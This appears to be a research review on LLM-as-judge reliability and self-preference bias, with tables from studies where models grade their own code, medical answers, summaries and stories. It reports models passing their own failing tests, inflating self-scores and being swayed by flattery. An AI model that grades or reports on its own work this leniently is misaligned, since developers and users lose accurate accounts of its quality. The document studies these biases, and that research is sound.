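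A user who asks for an original story has no professional version to supply, so the lowest figures in the table are the most relevant to self-scores.

### Professional work

*GDPval* tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a legal document or a slide deck. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Specialists compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons on 220 of the tasks, excluding 12 it could not grade reliably. In figures published in October 2025, the grader agreed with a specialist 65.7% of the time, while two specialists agreed 70.8% of the time.

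OpenAI's five-point gap compares the grader with another specialist, but a perfect judge, which always picks the work most specialists would prefer, could agree with specialists more often. Two specialists agree 70.8% of the time. If every comparison were equally hard, and ignoring ties, each specialist would side with the majority about 82% of the time, because 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.71, and so would agree with the perfect judge equally often. If specialists were instead unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, the perfect judge would agree with a specialist only 70.8% of the time. The grader therefore falls short of a perfect judge by somewhere between 5 and 16 points.

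The grader did worse on work by capable OpenAI models, which are related to it. Bias toward related models could explain this, but so could the difficulty of the comparisons, since specialists also agreed with each other less when a model's work was close in quality to the professional's. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading.

HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's test of health advice, uses GPT-4.1 to mark whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric that physicians wrote for that conversation. The physicians had therefore already done the hardest part of the judgement, deciding what a good answer should contain. When OpenAI compared a sample of the model's marks with physicians' own, the model agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. It is easier to agree on whether an answer tells the patient to seek emergency care than on whether a story is moving.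 Even with a rubric, a model judge can still be lenient towards its own answers.

### Research proposals and reports

Experts often disagree about research, which can make a judge look worse than it is. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked five experts to compare ten pairs of research reports produced by AI systems. On average, two experts preferred the same report 58% of the time. An LLM judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. By the reasoning used for *GDPval*, even a perfect judge would be expected to agree with individual experts at most about 70% of the time. Because there were only ten pairs, the plausible range for the 68% figure is 54% to 80%.

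*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports similar figures for research proposals. A specialised model agreed with two annotators 77% of the time on which proposal would have more impact, and GPT-5.1 agreed with them about 72% of the time on originality. Each figure is based on about 60 judgements and excludes ties, which are presumably the closest comparisons.

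Model judges can match experts poorly even when the experts agree with each other. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared AI-written literature reviews and found that experts had an agreement rate of 0.86 on overall usefulness. Two LLM judges from different developers had an agreement rate above 0.7 with each other on every criterion, including those on which they matched the experts poorly. The paper suggests that both judges favoured fluent, well-formatted reviews and gave too little weight to whether the cited literature supported the claims. A developer who had only the two models' verdicts would have seen no sign of this problem. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work that found a similar bias in peer reviews, where models focused on technical validity and paid less attention to novelty than expert reviewers did.

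### When the experts change their minds

Even an expert's rating of a research plan is a forecast, which can be tested by carrying out the plan. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, using ideas that expert reviewers had rated in an earlier study. The ideas were about methods of prompting language models. Human researchers had written some of them, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the rest. Si, Hashimoto and Yang paid 43 researchers to carry out 43 of the ideas, assigned at random. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Both sets of reviewers used scales from 1 to 10.

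| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure. After the experiments, the overall score of the AI ideas fell by 1.98 points and that of the human ideas by 0.63, which left the AI ideas slightly behind. That final difference is too small to be reliable with 43 projects, but the difference between the two falls is statistically significant.

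Reviewers of a written idea often assumed that it would work. One wrote that the paper would deserve acceptance if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that their success was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that the first group had overlooked. Some AI ideas were also too ambitious to carry out in three months. For six of them, the researchers replaced the planned human evaluations with automatic scoring. Leaving those six out hardly changes the result.

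The first scores were also poor at predicting which ideas would do well. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. With about 20 ideas in each group and noisy ratings, these results don't rule out a modest positive relationship, but a strong one is unlikely.

The study used only human reviewers, although Si and colleagues say their earlier study also revealed limitations of language models as judges of ideas. The study matters for self-scores because a model's score for its research plan can be compared with expert ratings of either the proposal or the completed project. A model that gave its plans an average of 5.4 would have matched the first panel exactly but scored them two points too high by the second panel's ratings. Agreement with experts on a proposal therefore shows only that the model shares their expectations,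 including the mistaken ones. Fiction can't be tested by experiment in this way, though a panel might also change its mind about a story outline after reading the finished story.

### Easy contrasts and close calls

Most judges agree well with experts when the works differ a lot. For example, a judge might agree with experts on 95% of obvious pairs and 55% of close ones. It would score 91% on a test with 90 obvious pairs and 10 close ones, but 59% if the proportions were reversed. An agreement figure therefore means little without a description of the pairs.

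In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had an LLM judge score film and story plots. Plots by people averaged 2.69 and plots by language models 2.02. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a random human plot would score higher than a random AI plot about 76% of the time. The judge also scored accepted and rejected papers from a machine learning conference, matched on soundness and presentation so that they would differ mainly in the originality of their ideas. The accepted papers averaged 2.84 and the rejected ones 2.85. The judge therefore did not separate the two groups at all, though conference decisions are too noisy for any judge to have separated them cleanly. Its verdicts on the same item were consistent across three runs only 40% of the time.

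The same pattern appears in professional work. In *GDPval*, the grader and the specialists agreed most when assessing weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's.

Correlations shrink similarly when the stories are closer in quality. Suppose a judge's scores on a mixed set of stories have a variance of 1 and correlate with a panel's scores at 0.80. Then 0.64 of that variance reflects quality as the panel sees it, and 0.36 is error. In a set where the standard deviation of quality is half as large, the quality variance falls to 0.16 while the error stays at 0.36, so the correlation drops to the square root of 0.16/0.52, or 0.55. If the standard deviation is a quarter as large, the correlation is 0.32.

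Several drafts of one story by one model are likely to be close in quality. A judge that could reliably tell poems in *Poetry* from poems on a beginners' forum might still be close to guessing when choosing between those drafts.

### A judge that scores everything two points high

Nearly all the figures so far measure discrimination (whether a judge ranks work as the experts do), not calibration (whether it gives the same scores). Suppose a panel gives five essays 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and a judge that adds two points, as model B does, gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The rankings are identical, but a magazine that publishes essays scoring at least 7 would publish one essay using the panel's scores and three using the judge's.

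| Measure | This judge | A judge that matches the panel exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the panel | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pairs of essays put in the same order | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average gap from the panel | +2 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Essays accepted by the magazine | 3 | 1 |

The extra two points don't affect correlation because its formula uses only each score's distance from the average. Adding 2 to every score also adds 2 to the average, so the distances stay the same. Krippendorff's alpha does change, because it compares the actual gaps between raters with the gaps expected if their scores were shuffled at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it can fall below 0. If the panel had given four essays 5, 5, 6 and 6, and the judge had again added 2 to each, alpha would be −0.40 even though both ranked the essays in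 the same order.

This may be part of what happened with the summaries. The two judges in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* had negative alphas on fluency, and they scored it much lower than the experts did. The researchers also fitted probes, simple statistical models that predict a rating from an LLM's internal activity. The probes reached alphas of 0.42 to 0.60 on fluency, so the judges contained information about fluency that their scores did not reflect. Some of that improvement could come from moving the scores to the experts' level, since a probe fitted to expert ratings learns their level as well as their order.

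A model can inflate its ratings without lowering its rank correlation with the correct ones. Sawicki and colleagues had models sort 90 poems, one at a time, into three tiers that should have held 30 each. Claude 3 Opus put 23 in the top tier and 20 in the bottom one, while a version of GPT-4 from April 2024 put 42 in the top tier and only one in the bottom. Both had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the true tiers, but Claude placed 60% of the poems correctly and GPT-4 only 38%. The researchers suspect that training encourages models to avoid negative feedback and extreme verdicts, which is one reason they had the models rank the poems in their other experiments. A model asked for a single score of its own work does no ranking.

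### From other authors' work to the model's own

A model's scores for its own drafts can help someone choose between them only if the model agrees with experts about other authors' work. Without that agreement, the model could at best learn the average rating of its own stories and give every story that score.

A model that agrees with experts can still overrate the draft it picks as its best, even if it has no bias in favour of its own work. Suppose its scores for its drafts and a panel's ratings both average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the two correlate at 0.5. If the model writes eight drafts and shows the user the one it scores highest, that draft gets a self-score of 6.4 and a panel rating of 5.7 on average. The model's scores are right on average across all eight drafts, but its score for the chosen draft is about 0.7 too high because the highest-scoring draft is often one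 it happened to overrate.

A more serious problem is that a model may write and judge by the same taste. Suppose a model overrates ornate prose. In a varied set of stories by other authors, only a few are ornate, so the mistake barely lowers its agreement with experts. But if the model also writes ornate prose because of this taste, it will overrate almost every story it writes. Adding more experts to a test on other authors' work would not reveal this. Researchers would have to ask the experts to rate the model's own stories and compare those ratings with its self-scores.

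## Do judges overrate their own outputs?

*Self-preference bias* is how much more a judge overrates its own work than other authors' work. If a judge scores its own stories 2.5 points higher than a panel of readers does, and other authors' stories 2 points higher, its self-preference bias is half a point. Developers worry about this bias because they use model judges to compare products and to train new models. Removing it would not be enough for a user who wants an accurate self-score, since the judge could still add 2 points to every story.

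### A judge that prefers its own answers may be right

Early studies mostly measured how often a judge chose its own answers over other models'. Zheng and colleagues, whose 2023 work helped establish the use of LLMs as judges, called a judge's tendency to favour its own answers self-enhancement bias. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models favoured their own news summaries, and that this preference was correlated with their ability to recognise them. But a model that writes better summaries than other models should choose its own more often, so a high rate of doing so isn't enough to show bias.

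Differences in answer quality can badly distort measures of a judge's bias toward its own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge pairs of answers written by all four. No judge saw its own answers, but some came from other models in its family. Qwen judges gave Qwen answers 16 points more support than they gave other families' answers, while Yi judges gave Yi answers slightly less. But Qwen had also written the best answers and Yi the worst. The researchers then held the answers fixed and compared the support they got from judges in the same family with the support they got from judges in the other three. By this measure, Qwen and Yi judges each favored their own family's answers by 7.6 points.

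### The DBG score

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, dealt with quality by bringing in a *gold judgement*, the majority verdict of three outside models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Their DBG score is the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

$$\text{DBG} = \text{share of comparisons the judge awards itself} - \text{share the gold judges award it}$$

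For example, Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of comparisons. The gold judges preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%, so Qwen underrated its own answers, with a DBG score of −2.2 points. Llama preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of the same comparisons, so comparing Qwen's judgments with Llama's alone would make Qwen seem to overrate its answers slightly.

The reliability of the gold judgement depends on the three models used to produce it. People who compared 100 pairs of answers agreed with it on 74. Given how often the stronger model won in each set of judgements, they would have agreed on about 54 by chance.

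Chen and colleagues also found that DBG scores fell as models got larger, from 41.7 points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. They concluded that larger models are less biased, but random judging by the small models could also explain the trend. The opponent in these comparisons was a 70-billion-parameter model, which must have written the better answer nearly every time. If the gold judges picked the smallest model's answer in 8% of comparisons, and that model judged at random, it would pick its own answer 50% of the time and get a DBG score of 42 without any bias toward its own work.

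### How much is ordinary error on hard questions?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than another model's reference answer, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with a third model's, also worse than the reference, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for that one. The second probability measures how likely the judge is to choose a worse answer to that question when neither answer is its own. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts as self-preference. If a judge votes for its own worse story with 40% probability, and for the third model's with 35%, its self-preference is 5 percentage points and the other 35 are ordinary error.

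The researchers reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

Their results for Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, support the coin-toss explanation. The middle column below is the first column minus the reported bias.

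| Size of judge (parameters) | Vote for own losing answer | Vote for another model's losing answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest models were guessing. Larger models made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but a larger share of their mistakes favoured their own outputs. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the baseline accounts for less than half of the original figure.

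So the 10.4% average is a poor guide to any particular case. It includes experiments where the difference was negative, which offset those where it was positive, and it mixes very different tasks. About 1% of the measured bias remained on a set of maths problems, compared with 17% on translation, 21% on AlpacaEval and 32% on questions that test truthfulness. Stories have more in common with the open-ended tasks than with the maths, but the open-ended results are less reliable because model judges decided which answers were worse. Unlike a wrong sum, a story can also lose to a reference narrowly or badly, so the third model's story may not have lost by the same margin as the judge's own.

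The most striking result came from the summaries in Panickssery and colleagues' study. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries, and GPT-3.5 behaved similarly. The original evidence of self-preference therefore did not hold up, but the reversal needs to be replicated because each test used only 59 to 173 inferior summaries and relied on GPT-5's labels.

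### Counting the failures a judge lets through

A rubric seems to leave a judge less room for favouritism, since it has to say only whether each criterion is met. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, checked whether that is so. They look only at criteria that an answer fails, and count how often the judge passes them anyway. If *O*(*J*, *G*) is the share of author *G*'s failed criteria that judge *J* wrongly passes, their ratio is

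$$R(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated models } G}$$

Suppose a judge wrongly passes 30 of 100 failed criteria in its own work and 20 of 100 in work by models outside its family. The ratio of the two rates is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. A judge that wrongly passes 30 of 100 in every model's work is lenient, but its ratio is 1.

Twelve models from five families each wrote a set of answers and then judged all twelve sets. Two of the three benchmarks had criteria that a program can check. IFEval had 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and the LiveCodeBench sample had 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests. The third benchmark, HealthBench, had 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria.

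On IFEval eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly so once sampling error is allowed for. When the researchers had judges pick the better of two answers instead of marking criteria, self-preference was much stronger. The other benchmarks separated the models more. This table shows six of the twelve:

| Judge | LiveCodeBench: own failures passed | LiveCodeBench: others' failures passed | Ratio | HealthBench: own failures passed | HealthBench: others' failures passed | Ratio |
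|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 10.2% | 9.1% | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54 | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 |

GPT-5 has a ratio of 20 even though 97% of its verdicts on LiveCodeBench were correct. Its own code failed only 337 tests, but it wrongly judged 128 of those failures, more than a third, as passes. These mistakes barely affect its accuracy because they make up only 0.2% of its roughly 68,000 verdicts. The ratio is high because it divides by GPT-5's error rate on unrelated models' code, which was very low, with 252 of 17,722 failures wrongly passed.

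Part of the ratio comes from difficulty, because a strong programmer's remaining bugs are subtle and harder for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B, 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Each estimate rests on 209 to 247 tests and has a wide margin of error, but all are well above 1.

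Even the remaining excess need not mean that a judge favors answers because they are its own. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the code, it may misread the problem again when it checks the code. That would still be a serious weakness in a self-score. Repeated misreading may not fully explain the excess, because Roytburg and colleagues got similar results, with more sampling error, when they used only third-model answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's own.

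On HealthBench, the ratios were smaller, and some were below 1. Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.71, meaning it was harsher on its own failures than on other models'. When Pombal and colleagues compared each judge only with models of similar ability, Maverick's ratio stayed at 0.71 and GPT-5's fell to 1.38, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.90 to 1.13. A judge's apparent harshness toward its own outputs can therefore depend on which models it is compared with.

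Small differences in how judges treat failures can add up to large differences in scores. After a correction for each judge's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B raised its own HealthBench score by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6. Maverick's score for itself barely changed despite its low ratio. The ratio counts only failures that a judge marks as successes, while a score also depends on successes that it marks as failures.

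The evidence is mixed on whether judges favour their own outputs more when the criteria are softer. Self-preference was stronger on criteria in HealthBench's communication theme, though the estimate is very uncertain. It was not stronger on criteria that assessed communication quality than on those that assessed accuracy.

### Newer models and equally good answers

Those studies used older models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

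Each of the eight models ranked itself higher than the other models ranked it, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average barely changed, to 1.26, when the scoring rubric was removed. In longer consultations with a simulated patient, the gap was about half as large.

The measure slightly exaggerates how much judges promote their own answers. When a judge moves its own answer up one place, another answer moves down one, so outside judges rank each answer lower partly because they promote their own. If every judge promotes its own answer by *d* places in a list of eight, the other seven answers each drop by *d*/7 places on average, and the measured gap is 8*d*/7. A gap of 1.22 places then corresponds to a promotion of about 1.07 places.

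It also measures disagreement between models. Ansari and colleagues reported their results before the planned physician review was finished, so nobody knows whether the physicians would have agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol or with the seven models that ranked it lower.

The same study shows that a judge can score its own answers low and still rank them high. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the other judges scored them, but ranked them above 93.7% of the competition. It apparently scores all answers harshly and its own less so, which means a user who saw only its self-score would think it underrates its own work.

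Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to compare only answers of equal quality. Two models scored answers to 100 varied instructions, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They then counted how often each of 20 models chose its own answer from such a pair, whichever order it read them in, and subtracted a baseline from pairs in which neither answer was its own. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%.

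The baseline corrects for less than the researchers claim. For each pair of answers by other authors, they designated one answer as the target and counted how often the judge picked it. Since either answer could be the target, the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. This corrects for judges whose choice depends on the order, but not for judges that favor a particular style. A judge that favors bullet points and also writes them would score as self-preferring, even if it favored another author's bullet points just as much.

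Results for Claude models show that a model's bias for or against its own work can vary with the method used to measure it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models in Yang and colleagues' pairs and was close to neutral on HealthBench, but it was nearly twice as lenient with its own code. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, ranked its own medical answers 0.65 places higher than other judges did.

### Familiar wording

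*Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, based on the probability it assigns to each piece. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. An earlier study by Wataoka and colleagues found that judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, which suggests that judges may prefer their own writing because it is familiar.

Awuni and colleagues recorded how predictable each answer was to each judge. Pieces of text from the judge's own model family were about twice as probable as those from other families. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated effect of sharing a family fell by 61%. They present this result as descriptive, not causal. Two models with similar training might assign high probability to the same text and also, for a separate reason, rate it highly.

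Pombal and colleagues found less support for the familiarity explanation. When they compared judges' own outputs with similarly predictable outputs from other models, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, though only 1.03 on HealthBench. Both ratios would have been 1 if familiarity explained all of the bias. It probably explains some of it, and it could matter more for fiction than for code. Stock phrases are predictable to most models, so a judge that rewards predictability would overrate clichés in both its own stories and other models' stories.

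Judges may also favor their own outputs because of their style. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a pair in the same attractive or humorous manner, which kept the content but removed each author's stylistic habits. The DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 with the attractive rewrite. In a story, though, style is much of what the judge is supposed to assess.

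### Recognising one's own text

A judge may favour its own work because it recognises it. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for code the judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for its own code that it failed to recognise. The difference was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78) and IFEval (1.16 and 1.09).

This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, because a model that rates a piece of code highly may be more likely to label it as its own. Recognition also can't easily explain the family effect, since Awuni and colleagues never showed the judges their own answers. Experiments that change the author's name but not the text can isolate the effect of believed authorship.

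### Length and shared training

Most judges rate longer answers higher. In Ansari and colleagues' data, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Length affects self-preference less consistently. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs to 5.32 for the longest quarter, perhaps because bugs are harder to find in long programs. There was no trend on IFEval. In the medical study, models favoured themselves less when their single answers were longer than usual, but more when their conversations were longer than usual.

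Chen and colleagues tested the effect of shared training data by fine-tuning two unrelated models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on the same conversations. Llama's DBG score fell from 10.5 points to 2.1, and Qwen's fell from 2.1 to 1.1, probably because the models now wrote more alike and each had less reason to prefer one answer to the other. The lower scores don't show that the models became better judges, because the scores could also have fallen if both models had learned the same bad preferences from the conversations.

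Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges also favoured other models that had been trained on the judges' writing. If a developer uses one model to write training stories for a second, the first model will probably score the second's work too generously.

### Mixed panels of judges

The usual remedy is to have models from several developers vote. Pombal and colleagues combined the verdicts of five judges, one from each family, and recalculated the ratio for each member's own outputs. On LiveCodeBench, the panel still overrated GPT-5's code, but the ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio fell from 1.78 to 1.29. Voting did not improve the ratio for Qwen 3 235B, which had shown no bias towards itself. On IFEval, none of the reductions was large enough to rule out chance.

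A vote works as long as the judges don't make the same mistakes, but these judges shared some of theirs. On tests that every author's code had failed, the five judges agreed somewhat more than chance would predict. Those tests had only one right verdict, so the extra agreement came from shared errors. The accuracy of the individual judges also affected self-preference much more than the number of families they came from.

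The choice of judges can change which answer wins. Awuni and colleagues used a panel of judges from four model families as their standard and compared it with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two models that wrote the answers. The result changed in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of this is due to general unreliability, since the judges reversed 55% of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

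A more basic limitation of panels is that they can't provide a self-score. When a user asks a model how good its lighthouse story is, that model is the only judge. A developer can replace it with five other judges and may get a better score, but that score will no longer be the model's opinion of its own work.

### Other remedies

Some methods keep a single judge but change how it compares answers. Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four models with strong self-preference. The bias fell by 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat and by much less, on average, in the other three. The judges could still identify clearly better answers about as well as before.

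Asking the judge to reason first has not reliably reduced self-preference. Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes made the bias slightly worse, and Roytburg and colleagues found that it increased the bias in Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues saw no reduction when they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval. Presumably, a judge that is wrong about its own answer can use the extra reasoning to justify its error.

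Pombal and colleagues also suggest dropping criteria on which judges often disagree, because self-preference is stronger on them. That seems sensible for a test of instruction-following, but in a rubric for fiction it would probably remove questions such as whether the ending is moving and keep ones such as whether the story has a title.

### When models set the standard

For IFEval and LiveCodeBench, a program decided which criteria an answer had failed. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but Pombal and colleagues had no physicians' verdicts on these answers. They instead used a majority vote of five of the twelve judges as the reference, with one judge from each family and GPT-oss-120B rather than GPT-5 representing OpenAI. GPT-5's ratio of 1.54 therefore means it departed from that vote in its own favour more often than in other models' favour.

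Every judge therefore had either itself or a relative in the vote, which hides some of the bias. GPT-oss-120B's ratio is 1.00 in the table, but it rose to 1.26 when the researchers took its own family out of the vote. GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and most other ratios hardly changed.

Removing one family can't reveal a preference that all the families share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives an example of such a preference. Model judges' ratings of how verbose a response was correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Adding more model judges would make the average follow length more closely.

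Awuni and colleagues came closest to using a human standard for open-ended work. Two researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing who wrote them. The family effect was unchanged after accounting for their verdicts, which is good evidence that better answers don't fully explain it. But the researchers agreed on only 266 pairs, they were experts in language technology rather than writing, and the test covered answers from models related to the judge rather than the judge's own.

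The evidence has a large gap where quality is a matter of taste. If the voting models share the judge's preference for ornate prose, they and the judge could both give the judge's story an 8 when readers give it a 5, and the study would report no self-preference. To measure how much of that three-point difference is self-preference rather than a shared taste for ornate prose, researchers would need readers' blind ratings of the judge's stories and of equally ornate stories by other authors.

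## What changes when only the named author changes?

Researchers can test whether a model favours certain authors by showing it the same text twice and changing only what they say about the author. Any consistent difference between the scores then comes from the attribution, because a general taste, such as a liking for ornate prose, would affect both scores equally. Researchers would still need a reference panel to tell which score is right.

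### The same answer in two places

Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's. The assistant's turns normally contain the model's own replies, but a researcher can insert text the model never produced. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used this to test for *ownership bias*, which is a model's higher confidence in an answer when it appears as the model's own than when it appears as someone else's.

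Their main test used six open-weight models and MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They put one option in the assistant's turn and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct, then put the same option in the user's turn and asked again. They did this for all four options, so most of the answers that appeared as the model's own were wrong, and many were answers it would not have chosen.

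They also measured the model's confidence in three ways. First, they asked whether the answer was correct and took the probability the model assigned to the word "true". They also asked it to state its confidence as a percentage, and to pick one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers between 0 and 1. The table shows how much higher confidence was when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn.

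| Model | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Chosen phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

All 18 differences are positive and statistically significant, but their size depends heavily on how the researchers asked. Qwen3 30B's confidence, for example, rose by 0.07 on one measure and 0.46 on another. Larger models were not reliably less biased. The newer GPT-5.2's confidence rose by 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22. The bias also appeared on maths word problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without answer options, where the average rises ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

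Only one option in four is correct, so a model's average confidence across the options should be 25%. Depending on the method, average confidence was between 34% and 61% when the answer appeared in the user's turn, and between 50% and 79% when it appeared in the assistant's turn. The models were therefore overconfident in both cases, and more so when the answer was presented as their own.

Some of this may be a sensible inference from the false premise that the model chose the answer. These six models are right 58% to 83% of the time when they choose an option themselves, so a model that really had chosen an answer would have good reason to put its probability well above 25%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a model relies on its own process for generating answers. This justification is much weaker for fiction, since a model having written the lighthouse story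 is little evidence that the story is good.

### Moving the answer to the user's turn

The researchers propose presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. On MMLU, this cut the expected calibration error by an average of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 for the three methods, without retraining.

Most of that improvement could come from lower scores rather than better judgement. Stated percentages averaged about 79% in the assistant's turn and 61% in the user's, while the correct average was 25%. The squared gaps from 25% are 0.29 and 0.13, so the lower average accounts for about 0.16 of the 0.195 fall in mean squared error. Subtracting 18 points from every percentage in the assistant's turn would have produced most of the same improvement.

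Moving a model's answers to the user's turn can lower its confidence too far. That didn't happen on MMLU, where the models were overconfident both before and after the move, but three-quarters of the answers in that test were wrong, which favours any method that lowers confidence. A model that is right on about 80% of the answers it actually gives, and reports 80% confidence, would become underconfident if the move took off 18 points and left it at 62%. The move also reduced average calibration error on the maths problems and the other open questions, so overshooting was not a general problem for these models. Anyone using it on a different model would still have to check, and for stories that means paying for panel ratings.

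Flattery is a bigger worry for creative work than for exam answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues argue that flattery cannot have been the main influence in their tests, because the models had less confidence in the user's answers than in their own. But their prompts supplied an exam answer without comment, whereas people who share a story usually hope to hear that it is good. Mytsyk and colleagues found that a user's opinion can change a model's answers. If a model added half a point to its own stories and a full point to its users' stories, presenting its story as the user's would raise the score by half a point. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues leave open whether ownership bias extends to subjective tasks.

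### Labels on story ideas

A developer could avoid flattery by attributing the story to a third party, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that this attribution introduced its own bias.

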